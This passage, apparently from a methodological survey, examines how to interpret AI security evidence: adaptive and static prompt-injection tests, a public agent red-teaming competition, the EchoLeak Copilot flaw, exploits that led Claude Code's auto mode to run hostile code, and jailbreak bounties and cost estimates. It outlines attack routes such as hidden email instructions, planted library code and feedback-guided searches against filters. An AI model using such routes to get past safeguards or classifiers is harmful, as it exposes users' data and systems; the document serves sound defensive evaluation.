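| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard both look perfect in the static test. PIGuard is more robust, but it almost halves the number of ordinary tasks completed.

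On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the static attack failed every time even with no defence, so any defence would have scored 0% on it. The search succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model and 47% of the time with Spotlighting. With about 80 test cases, that difference is probably too large to be chance. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences of this kind add no robustness, which fits their results for the other models better than this one.

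Human attackers were the most successful. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attacked, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The study has other limits. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. They tested most defences on the benchmarks from the original papers, so the success rates can't be used to rank all 12 defences. They also left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text. Their attacks would have been certain to fail against these designs in most of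 the chosen scenarios. They think such designs suit only some tasks, but the omission means the study doesn't show that every known kind of defence fails.

### Adaptation over several rounds

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured the effect of adaptation on newer models. It used 21 scenarios, such as getting an assistant that audits vendors to give one of them an undeserved high score. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered earlier rounds but the defender did not, as if the attacker had opened a new conversation each time.

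| Defender | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising when the contests ended, so 15 rounds may not be enough to show what a patient attacker could do.

This increase could in principle come from repetition alone. If the true first-round success rate were 0.5%, a defender would have a 21% chance of recording no first-round successes in the 315 contests each one faced. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 7.2% of the time without any learning. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) notes that the right comparison is with ASR@k for an attacker who simply repeats a one-message attack.

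Jain and colleagues ran a separate experiment on three scenarios in which only some attackers could see their earlier attempts. Each attacker had 15 attempts. Those that could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while the others succeeded in none. This is strong evidence that learning from earlier attempts helped the attackers in these scenarios.

Adapting to the defence doesn't always help the attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gave an attacking model ten turns to learn from its failures and found that repeating the first turn ten times would have worked better. The paper calculated the figure for repetition from the first-turn success rate, which makes it too high if some goals were harder than others. The attacking model may also have been bad at learning.

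Jain and colleagues took the messages from 62 successful contests and resent them unchanged. The messages worked 67% of the time against the model they were first used on, but only 12% of the time against the other two. Testing a model with a static set of attacks collected from another would usually have made it look much safer than it was against an attacker who adapted to it.

Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-message attacks with longer conversations on 15 commercial models in *Proprietary Problems*. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. With longer conversations, the success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell for three Amazon models, by 35 percentage points in one case. An attacker who can hold a conversation can always send the single message first, so the rate could fall only if the two tests used different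 attacks. Because the attacks differed, the increases can't be due entirely to adaptation.

### One competition, three success rates

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 models from the leading companies, in 44 simulated jobs such as handling medical records or shopping for a user. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and about 62,000 succeeded.

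The success rate per attempt was 3.4%. The organisers' own average, which counts user sessions, was 12.7%. But participants got every one of the 22 models to break its rules for every type of behaviour they targeted, so the share of agents broken was 100%.

The 100% is less surprising given the number of attempts. The 1.8 million attempts average about 1,860 for each pairing of a model with a job. Even if only 0.5% of attempts worked, at least one success in 1,860 would be almost certain. The 3.4% is hard to interpret because it combines attempts by experts and beginners, and includes both first guesses and polished attacks. Attacks hidden in content that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. An agent's risk therefore also depends on how much untrusted material it reads.

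The organisers then chose 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks succeeded for 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten attempts they succeeded for nearly all behaviours on most models. This static set was much harder to resist than the replayed messages in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, probably because it came from a far larger pool of attacks by skilled people. A static set can therefore be a demanding test while it is new. The organisers planned to keep theirs private and update it, so that developers couldn't train on it.

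### What adaptive tests cost and assume

Adaptive tests are expensive. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, which searches for a string to append to a request, uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one short string. The prizes alone in the 2025 competition came to $171,800. Many developers can't afford to run adaptive tests for every update, but they can rerun a static list at little cost.

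The success rate also depends on the attacker. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the best single attacking model found 24 different successful attacks on Gemini, and all three attacking models together found 53, though they had three times as many contests. The attacking models also sometimes refused to attack. A low adaptive success rate may therefore reflect a weak attacker, and two companies' rates are hard to compare unless the same attackers put in similar effort. Rando and colleagues add that companies often update commercial models without announcing it, so nobody can repeat the test on the same system.

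These are good reasons to keep static tests for comparing versions and catching obvious failures, but not to accept a low static score as evidence that a defence works. Tramèr and colleagues also want researchers to include static tests, but as a sanity check in an appendix.

Another objection is that the attackers in these studies know too much. Athalye and colleagues reply that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the design and send queries, since developers can't count on keeping a design secret. When MELON ran on the open model Llama 3.3, 76% of attacks by a search with no information about the defence's design succeeded, compared with 95% when the search had that information. The people in the competition beat every defence they attacked without knowing which defences they faced, or whether there were any.

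Feedback may matter more than knowledge of the design. The evolutionary search had access to each filter's confidence that a message was an attack, and the human participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked. Someone who hides instructions on a web page usually sees none of this. They could practise on a similar agent of their own, but attacks replayed on a different model succeeded 12% of the time, which suggests that they would lose much of their advantage if their agent ran on a different model from the target.

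The hardest question is whether a defence that only slows attackers is worth having. Athalye and colleagues think a system is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues also give no credit to a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day, though they accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. Rando and colleagues mention the opposing view that layers of imperfect protection may be enough in practice.

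A success rate doesn't show how long a defence held, so *SIR* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, also counts the attempts before the first success. On Gemini, the defences in the table delayed the first success only slightly. PIGuard raised the median from 13 attempts to 46, and Spotlighting raised it to 14. If a company bans accounts after about 20 suspicious messages, PIGuard's increase could stop many attackers, though not those who can keep opening new accounts.

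Some simple defences reduce how often an adaptive attacker succeeds. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to trust the original task over later text that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, the attacker's success rate within 15 rounds fell from 41% to 26%. In two scenarios where the attacker faked someone's authority, successes fell from 23 out of 90 to none. In a scenario about keeping a password secret, the attacker succeeded 18 times out of 45 both with and without the paragraph.

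## What one working exploit establishes

Adaptive tests produce a success rate, but people who find flaws in working products more often publish a description of one attack. The description can prove that the attack has succeeded at least once. The risk to others depends on how often the attack works, what resources it requires, which systems it affects and whether a fix will keep working, and the description may cover none of these.

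### An advisory and a robustness table

A vulnerability advisory is a notice about a flaw in a particular product. Many advisories include the flaw's unique identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, a public list of recorded flaws. The identifier lets the vendor, its customers and outside researchers confirm that they are discussing the same flaw.

CVE-2025-32711, better known as EchoLeak, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could obtain confidential data by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to look up the email, Copilot could leak the data to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the service, published the CVE record in June 2025 and said the flaw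 had not affected any customers.

A robustness table in a machine learning paper contains different information from a security advisory. The table below compares the EchoLeak advisory and the discoverers' account of the exploit with Nasr and colleagues' results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| | EchoLeak | Robustness table |
|---|---|---|
| Affected system | Microsoft 365 Copilot before the repair | One model with each of several published defences |
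| Preconditions | The attacker can email someone who uses Copilot | Up to 800 attempts per scenario, with feedback |
| Impact | Leak of data that Copilot can read | None given; every achieved goal counts as 1 |
| Evidence | A working attack that the vendor confirmed | Success rates over a fixed set of scenarios |
| Fix | Microsoft repaired its servers; customers need do nothing | None; readers can compare the defences |

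An administrator can use the advisory to check whether the company runs the affected product and whether anything remains to be done. The robustness table does not help with that, but it shows that attackers succeeded less often against PIGuard than against Spotlighting, which matters to someone choosing between the two. EchoLeak allows no such comparison, because Aim Security attacked only one product.

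Advisories are less useful for AI services than for software that customers install themselves. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so customers have no version number to check, and nobody outside Microsoft can repeat the attack on the old version. Microsoft also didn't explain in its notice what it changed.

### What follows from one success

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming that serves only as an existence proof, and not as a measurement, can still turn up problems nobody had thought to look for. A test with a fixed list of goals would miss those. Their criticism of success rates doesn't apply to the bare claim that an attack works, unless someone uses that claim to argue that a system fails often or is less safe than a competitor.

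An exploit by itself establishes only a descriptive claim about the runs that were made, such as "The attack worked in three of five runs." This is easy to confuse with two other kinds of claim. "The attack usually works" is an inferential claim about runs that nobody has made yet. "The system is unsafe" is an evaluative claim, which depends on what people mean by safe as well as on the evidence.

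A rough formula shows what else a reader would need to know. The harm to expect from one attack is

$$N \cdot p \cdot w,$$

where $N$ is the number of times the attack reaches a system it might work on, $p$ is its chance of success each time, and $w$ is the harm that each success adds. A working exploit shows that $p$ was above zero on the system where the researcher tried it.

$N$ depends on how many people use the affected system and on how many attackers try the exploit. Cost affects $N$ too, but a CVE record has no field for it. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) describe how they got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees in July 2026 by combining a flaw in image-processing software with an error in OpenAI's sign-in system, and they include a section on the cost of discovery. That cost protects users only until someone publishes the method, since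 copying an attack is usually much cheaper than finding it.

The added harm $w$ is the harm an attacker can do with the exploit beyond what they could have done without it. If a jailbroken chatbot repeats a paragraph from a public encyclopedia, the exploit is real but $w$ is close to zero. EchoLeak gave an outsider access to private company data, so $w$ could be large even if $N$ stayed at zero until Microsoft repaired the flaw.

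### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Claude Code's auto mode is a good test of these distinctions because in August 2026 it had both a perfect score and a published exploit. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which can run commands on the user's computer. It used to ask for permission before most risky commands. In auto mode, a separate classifier model decides whether to allow them. Anthropic made auto mode the default on August 14 for new sessions on most individual and team plans.

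*Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) reports that when Claude Opus 5 is the agent, the smaller Sonnet 5 is the classifier. The classifier receives the commands the agent proposes to run but not the content they return, because that content might include text meant to manipulate the classifier. A separate probe screens incoming content for prompt injections.

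Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an evaluation that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm. The firm wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as sending out sensitive data. All 720 attempts failed against each of Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and the larger Fable 5. The same attacks succeeded 42 times out of 720 (5.83%) against GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of OpenAI's Codex agent.

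Zero successes don't prove that the true rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For $n = 720$, the bound is about 0.4%. Any higher success rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

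But ten runs of the same scenario may not be independent. If a scenario either always works or never works, the last nine runs reveal nothing that the first did not. The test then contains only 72 independent observations, and the bound rises to about 4%. Between these extremes, statisticians often use an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{720}{1 + 9\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. A correlation of just 0.1 reduces the 720 runs to about 379 and doubles the bound to 0.8%. Nobody can estimate $\rho$ from a test in which every run failed, so the cautious choice is 4%.

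Even this bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and did not adapt them to the models it reported on. This made the comparison fair, because the attacks were new to every model in it, but it also made the attacks weaker than ones built for the target.

The zero result is also weak evidence about auto mode itself. Without auto mode or other safeguards, the attacks succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. At that rate, another 2,160 attempts would produce no successes about 14% of the time even if auto mode did nothing. The evaluation is therefore much better evidence that the models resisted these particular attacks than that the classifier would stop an attack that got past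 the model.

Other tests that Anthropic published alongside this one are more informative about the classifier. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Readers could already see from this result that the classifier missed some dangerous commands, and Anthropic wrote that auto mode "does not eliminate risk".

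In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a software developer who often writes about prompt injection, found the comparison with human reviewers convincing but wanted independent confirmation of the reported zero. Willison doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from following a software package's ordinary-looking instructions to run a malicious program.

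### Three successes in five

Security researcher Johann Rehberger wanted to test whether the attack success rate of zero would hold against an attack designed for this system. He reported on August 26, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026), that ordinary-looking web content had led Opus 5 in auto mode to run hostile code when the user had only asked for a summary of a website.

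Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main version of the attack worked in three of five runs, and that two configurations of another version worked in three of five and four of five. The widely repeated "60 to 80%" comes from these counts. Rehberger himself called the sample small.

The uncertainty is easy to compute. For three successes in five, the lower 95% bound is the $p$ at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

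$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^j(1-p)^{5-j} = 0.025.$$

The solution is about 15%. The upper bound is about 95%, the $p$ at which three or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The table gives bounds calculated the same way for the other results, including a separate attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that veganmosfet published two weeks earlier.

| Result | What the rate describes | 95% bounds |
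|---|---|---|
| 0 of 720 | Trajectory Labs' attacks, all runs independent | 0 to 0.4% |
| 0 of 72 | The same attacks, only scenarios independent | 0 to 4% |
| 3 of 5 | Rehberger's main attack | 15 to 95% |
| 4 of 5 | His most successful configuration | 28 to 99% |
| 10 of 15 | His three sets of runs together | 38 to 88% |
| 6 of 10 | veganmosfet's attack | 26 to 88% |

The combined result of 10 successes in 15 runs is meaningful only if the three configurations are about equally likely to work. Five runs are too few to tell whether an attack works a quarter of the time or nearly always, so reporting four successes in five runs as "80%" greatly overstates the precision of the result.

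Three successes in five runs are enough to show that the attack is not a rare accident. If it worked only 1% of the time, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would be about one in 100,000. Users would be at risk even if the success rate were 15%, the low end of the plausible range. If ten developers sent their agents to the malicious website, the chance that at least one agent would run the hostile code would be $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 80%.

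### Why the results do not contradict each other

Cornelißen (2026) writes in *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff* that both figures in the title are correct. They measure different things. Trajectory Labs estimated the average success rate of the attacks in its own collection, while Rehberger estimated how often one particular attack succeeds when it is repeated.

Rehberger's attack was not among the 72 scenarios. If it had been, and it worked 60% of the time, all ten runs would have failed in only about one in 10,000 tests. But 72 scenarios can easily miss a whole type of attack. If one in every 100 scenarios that the firm might have written were of this type, the chance that none of the 72 would be is $0.99^{72}$, or about 48%. Running each scenario ten times helps to find attacks that work only occasionally, but not attacks missing from the collection.

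The attack may also fall outside what the evaluation was meant to measure. In an August 30 update to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that it was not a classic prompt injection, since the model never followed malicious instructions from the website, and preferred to call it a "confused environment attack". Rehberger's attack runs hostile code on the user's computer whatever it is called, but it is a prompt injection that the test missed only if the term includes traps as well as instructions. If the term includes only instructions, the test was never meant to cover such attacks.

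The criteria for success also differed. Trajectory Labs looked for actions that would harm the user, such as fraud or data theft. Rehberger's code opened the calculator. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* calls this the polite way to show that an attacker could have run anything. Code that can open a calculator can usually also steal files, so this difference seems less important than the others.

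Anthropic's main claim was that auto mode is at least as safe as how people actually handle permission requests. Rehberger's result doesn't refute this, because users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code and might well have approved each step of his attack. To test the claim, a researcher would have to run the same attack against users who approve commands by hand.

Rehberger found a problem that no success rate would have revealed. In a few runs, the agent detected that something was wrong and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the command. A classifier that lacks the agent's reason for stopping a program can treat the command as destructive. Chouldechova and colleagues defend red teaming without measurement as a way to find unexpected problems like this one. A developer can act on the problem without knowing how often it happens in attacks.

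### Anthropic's response

Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which closed the report as "Informative" and did not treat it as a vulnerability to fix. According to his paraphrase, quoted by The Next Web, the company described auto mode as a convenience that relies on a "best-effort classifier" and doesn't guarantee security. Anthropic did not expect the classifier to catch attacks made of steps that each look harmless. In its view, the real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access.

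Rehberger considers this hard to reconcile with publicising a rate of 0.00%. Crosley thinks the explanation is honest and that the mistake was to market the number as a property of the product. Crosley seems right, although the article that announced the rate also recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A reader who remembered only the 0.00% would have expected more protection than Anthropic was willing to promise.

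The response also shows why the number of advisories is a poor measure of how many attacks work. Claude Code has a sandbox, which is supposed to confine the agent's commands to part of the computer, and at least two flaws in it have CVE records (CVE-2026-39861 and CVE-2026-25725). An escape from the sandbox counts as a vulnerability because it breaks a promise Anthropic made about the product. Anthropic had made no such promise about auto mode, so an attack that ran hostile code on the user's computer did not count, and a buyer who searched only for CVE records would not have found it.

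In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps too.

### A separate exploit from AI Now

The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation often critical of the AI industry, published an exploit against Claude Code in auto mode and against Codex. Its researchers added misleading material and a malicious program to a copy of an open-source library. When a user asked the agent to check the library for security problems, the agent ran the program.

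The report has much of what an advisory should contain. It lists four versions of Claude Code, with the models Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and one version of Codex, with GPT-5.5. Both agents had their standard configuration, without extra plugins or settings files. The attacker needs to control the library's files, which could happen if the maintainer is hostile or someone breaks into the project.

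AI Now reports a working exploit against Sonnet 5 in auto mode, which scored 0 out of 720 in Trajectory Labs' evaluation. The newest version of Claude Code that AI Now lists is 2.1.199, while Trajectory Labs tested 2.1.205. An update in between might have stopped the exploit, but the evaluation can't show this unless its scenarios included a similar attack.

The researchers tailored the attack to Claude Code, but it also worked unchanged on Codex, which is AI Now's best evidence about how widely the attack works. Two agents from different companies shared the weakness, so it probably isn't a peculiarity of one classifier. But this is a single case, and the attacks that Jain and colleagues replayed on other models usually failed.

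Someone who can plant malicious code in a library can already harm the people who install and run it. AI Now's exploit adds a way to harm people who were careful enough to have an agent check the library first, which is awkward for companies that advertise their agents for this purpose.

AI Now goes further and warns against government and industry plans to speed up the use of AI for cyber defence. It argues that such agents open new ways into the systems they are supposed to protect, which may cancel out the benefits. The exploit proves that one such way in exists. Whether it cancels out the benefits depends on how many flaws the agents find, how many attackers would use this route and how well isolation contains the damage, and one exploit can't settle any of these. On isolation, AI Now points out that sandboxes also have flaws, as the two CVE records show. Its argument is a good reason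 not to run such an agent on a computer that holds important passwords, but a much weaker reason to stop using agents for security reviews altogether.

### Whether a fix closes the class

Rerunning an exploit after a repair shows only whether that exploit still works. To find out whether the repair covers the whole class of attacks, someone has to try others that the developer has not seen.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested a repair to auto mode in this way before the August release. It first gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then ran a second set of attacks that it had withheld. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate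 fell from 12% to 7%.

The repair therefore generalised, but some attacks of the same class still worked. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not an estimate for real use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weak points. Apollo's result also predates Rehberger's attack, so it shows how to test a repair but not whether a repair would stop that attack.

A high block rate reported for a fix can apply to only one technique. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks the jailbreak that prompted US export controls on the models "in over 99% of cases". This figure doesn't show how often a jailbreak that works differently would succeed.

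In early September, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that narrowed what auto mode approves. For example, auto mode no longer approves certain attempts to get around network restrictions, and it asks the user before the agent first reads files outside its working folders. Crosley points out that Anthropic doesn't claim in the release notes that these changes would stop Rehberger's attack. It is not publicly known whether they would.

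Some fixes can block a whole class of attacks without anyone having to recognise each one. An agent without access to the user's passwords can't leak them, whether the attacker uses Rehberger's method or one nobody has thought of yet. Rehberger recommends this approach, along with isolation, restricted network access and monitoring. A reviewer can check this fix by examining what the agent can access. But the fix makes the agent less useful for work that needs those passwords, and a flaw in the isolation would undo some of the protection.

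### Weaknesses of exploits as evidence

Researchers publish the attacks that worked and seldom write about the ones that failed, even after a month of trying. Readers of security blogs therefore can't tell how many failed attempts went unreported. This makes a count of published exploits hard to interpret, though each exploit is still real.

Selection can also inflate the reported success rate of a single exploit. Suppose a researcher tries 20 variants of an attack, each with a true success rate of 30%, and runs each one five times. The chance that a given variant succeeds at least four times is about 3%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 46%. If one does, a report on the best variant alone would give a rate of 80% or more for an attack that works 30% of the time. Choosing the variant first and then running it again avoids this problem. Rehberger's figures show no sign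 of it, since he reported three sets of runs with similar results. The Next Web reports that he considers the figures representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive.

People who publish exploits also have interests. A security company gains customers by breaking into a famous product, and an organisation that opposes a policy gains an argument against it. The vendor has the opposite interest, and it chooses which evaluations to commission and publish. Readers therefore have reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on trust. rootxharsh and colleagues proved they had access to OpenAI's internal code by using an employee's account to propose a change to it, without reading anything confidential. OpenAI can check whether the proposal exists, but outsiders can't see it.

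Anthropic and Rehberger appear to agree on what happened but disagree about whether it is a vulnerability. Readers can judge that for themselves, but this is harder when only one side has spoken. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), published on December 5, reports a researcher's complaint that jailbreaks of Anthropic's chatbots still work and that the company doesn't answer emails about them. The researcher had described the jailbreaks in July with colleagues from the computer security team of the Software Engineering Institute in the US. That earlier description makes the complaint easier to take seriously, but the company's silence isn't evidence that the jailbreaks still work.

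Jailbreaks are also easier to dispute than attacks on agents. Anyone can see whether an agent has opened a calculator app, but it takes an expert to judge whether a page of chemistry would help a poisoner or is plausible nonsense.

Claims that outsiders can't inspect are the hardest to assess. One example is the universal jailbreak of July 2026, which its discoverers announced but did not open to inspection. There can be good reasons for this, since publishing a working jailbreak would let anyone use it. But "universal" is a claim about breadth, and even a genuine transcript of one forbidden answer would show only that the technique had worked once, on a request the discoverers had picked.

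People who discover a jailbreak could support a claim that it works broadly without revealing the method. A sceptic could choose ten requests at random from a long list and have the discoverers obtain answers from the target system on an account that the sceptic controls, so that nobody can substitute another model's output. If all ten attempts succeed, the lower 95% bound on the share of the list that the technique unlocks is $0.05^{1/10}$, or about 74%. Ten requests would be enough to show that the jailbreak is broad, but an expert would still have to judge whether the answers were correct and dangerous.

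Evaluations can be just as hard to inspect. Rehberger could not find a published name for the benchmark on which Anthropic reported zero successful attacks. Keeping the 72 scenarios private protects the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how closely any of them resembled the attack they are worried about.

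## What a failed search for exploits shows

A failed search for exploits may mean that the system has none or that the testers missed them. The result is more informative if the testers also report how long they searched, what resources an attacker would need to search further, or which attacks they have proved impossible.

### Claims that no observation can refute

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because security includes not failing in the future. Herley had used a password of six lowercase characters at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident. This could mean that the password is safe, or only that nobody has guessed it yet.

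No observation can refute the claim that a system is insecure or the claim that a particular measure is necessary for security. Let $Y$ be the set of systems that will never suffer a bad outcome, and $X$ the set of systems with a certain measure, such as an output filter. The claim that the filter is sufficient is $X \subseteq Y$, and one successful attack on a system with the filter refutes it. The claim that the filter is necessary is $Y \subseteq X$. To refute that, someone would have to find a system in $Y$ without the filter, and nobody can observe that a system belongs to $Y$.

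Herley worries that, in practice, defences accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding one but no observation can justify removing one. For example, someone who followed the advice to use a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise as much random information as the first 1,362 digits of π.

The claim that somebody will eventually jailbreak a chatbot is of this kind, and no failed search can refute it. Herley's partial remedy is to state what evidence would count against a claim. For example, a failed search can refute the claim that skilled people will jailbreak the chatbot within 3,000 hours.

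*Guarantees in Security* (2024) accepts that certainty is unattainable and proposes that security claims should evolve through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories do and Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do. This is good advice for a developer who has just received an exploit, but it is less helpful to one whose testers found none.

Another reply is that a failed search can be good evidence without being proof. Suppose that someone thinks an exploit exists with probability $\pi$, and that the search would find an existing exploit with probability $d$. After the search fails, the probability that an exploit exists is

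$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{1-\pi d}.$$

If $\pi$ is 50% and the search was thorough enough that $d$ is 90%, the probability falls to 9%. If $d$ is 20%, it falls only to 44%. Herley's point still holds, since the probability never reaches zero. But a person deciding whether to release a system can use a figure like 9% if they can roughly estimate $d$.

### Hours and participants

The simplest evidence about $d$ is the amount of effort that went into the search. In early 2025, Anthropic reported this effort for its Constitutional Classifiers, models that screen what users ask and what the chatbot answers. It offered invited testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined here as one technique that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and nobody succeeded.

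In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week, with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to break it. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic called borderline universal.

Chance alone could explain why the public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours when the bounty had produced none in 3,000. If people find one per 3,700 hours on average, the probability of finding none in 3,000 hours is $e^{-3000/3700}$, or about 44%. The bounty's result was compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate as high as one per 1,000 hours, so the later jailbreak should not have been a surprise.

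Besides hours, the two searches differed in the version tested, the questions, and the people. The version in the bounty refused too many harmless requests for practical use, and the public version was less strict.

Specialists can be much faster than a crowd. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, one of its researchers, reported that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. Finding a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

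The institute broke every system it tested, so its figures show how long it took to succeed, and readers don't have to guess what a longer search would have found. The increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours is progress, since it would stop most people who try a jailbreak out of curiosity. But 7 hours is one working day for a specialist, and a universal jailbreak needs to be found only once.

Davies also found that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks. So a developer can't assume that a more capable successor will take at least as long to break, and has to repeat the search on the new model.

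Ordinary use of a product is also a search for exploits, but nobody records the effort. If millions of people use a chatbot and nobody has reported a universal jailbreak, this counts as evidence only to the extent that people who find jailbreaks report them. Criminals have good reasons not to, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that even well-meaning researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell companies what they have found. In the formula above, $d$ is then the probability that somebody finds the exploit multiplied by the probability that they report it, so $d$ could be small even for a very popular product.

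### The price of a universal jailbreak

One person's hour of work is hard to compare with another's. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation that Gleave heads, uses dollars instead. For its AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues estimated what an attacker with FAR.AI's software would pay in model usage fees to find a universal jailbreak, which they define as one that achieves at least 75% of a domain's 72 goals.

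Running every attack on every goal would have been too expensive, so the researchers filtered the attacks in three stages. They first tried all 1,500 combinations of techniques (1,000 random and 500 from an expert) on eight goals per domain. Combinations that achieved at least four goals went on to 24 new ones, and those that achieved at least half of these went on to the full 72. An attack with a true success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage, so that stage should lose few universal jailbreaks.

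The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. The total spending must have been roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. Neither the random search nor the expert found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

An attacker who needs only one jailbreak can stop searching at the first success, but also has to run it on about 100 requests to be confident that it is reliable. Ten near-copies of one jailbreak also shorten the search less than ten different ones would. Timm and colleagues estimated this attacker's effort separately, with and without a quick first screening of each candidate.

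| Model | Average spending per jailbreak found | One jailbreak, with screening | One jailbreak, without screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102 to $206 | $719 to $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307 to $581 | $1,900 to $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The ranges for Grok and Gemini cover four of the five domains. In biology the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model, so their biology estimates are also "over $14,200".

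The order of the models is more reliable than the amounts. Varying how the attacker screens candidates moved the typical estimate for Grok between $120 and $925 but never changed the models' order. The order of domains is less stable. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls cyber Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak found, but cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four broken domains when the estimate is for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. The announcement also says $58 is enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested. However, the technical report counts jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain, and none of those from the random search was universal for biology.

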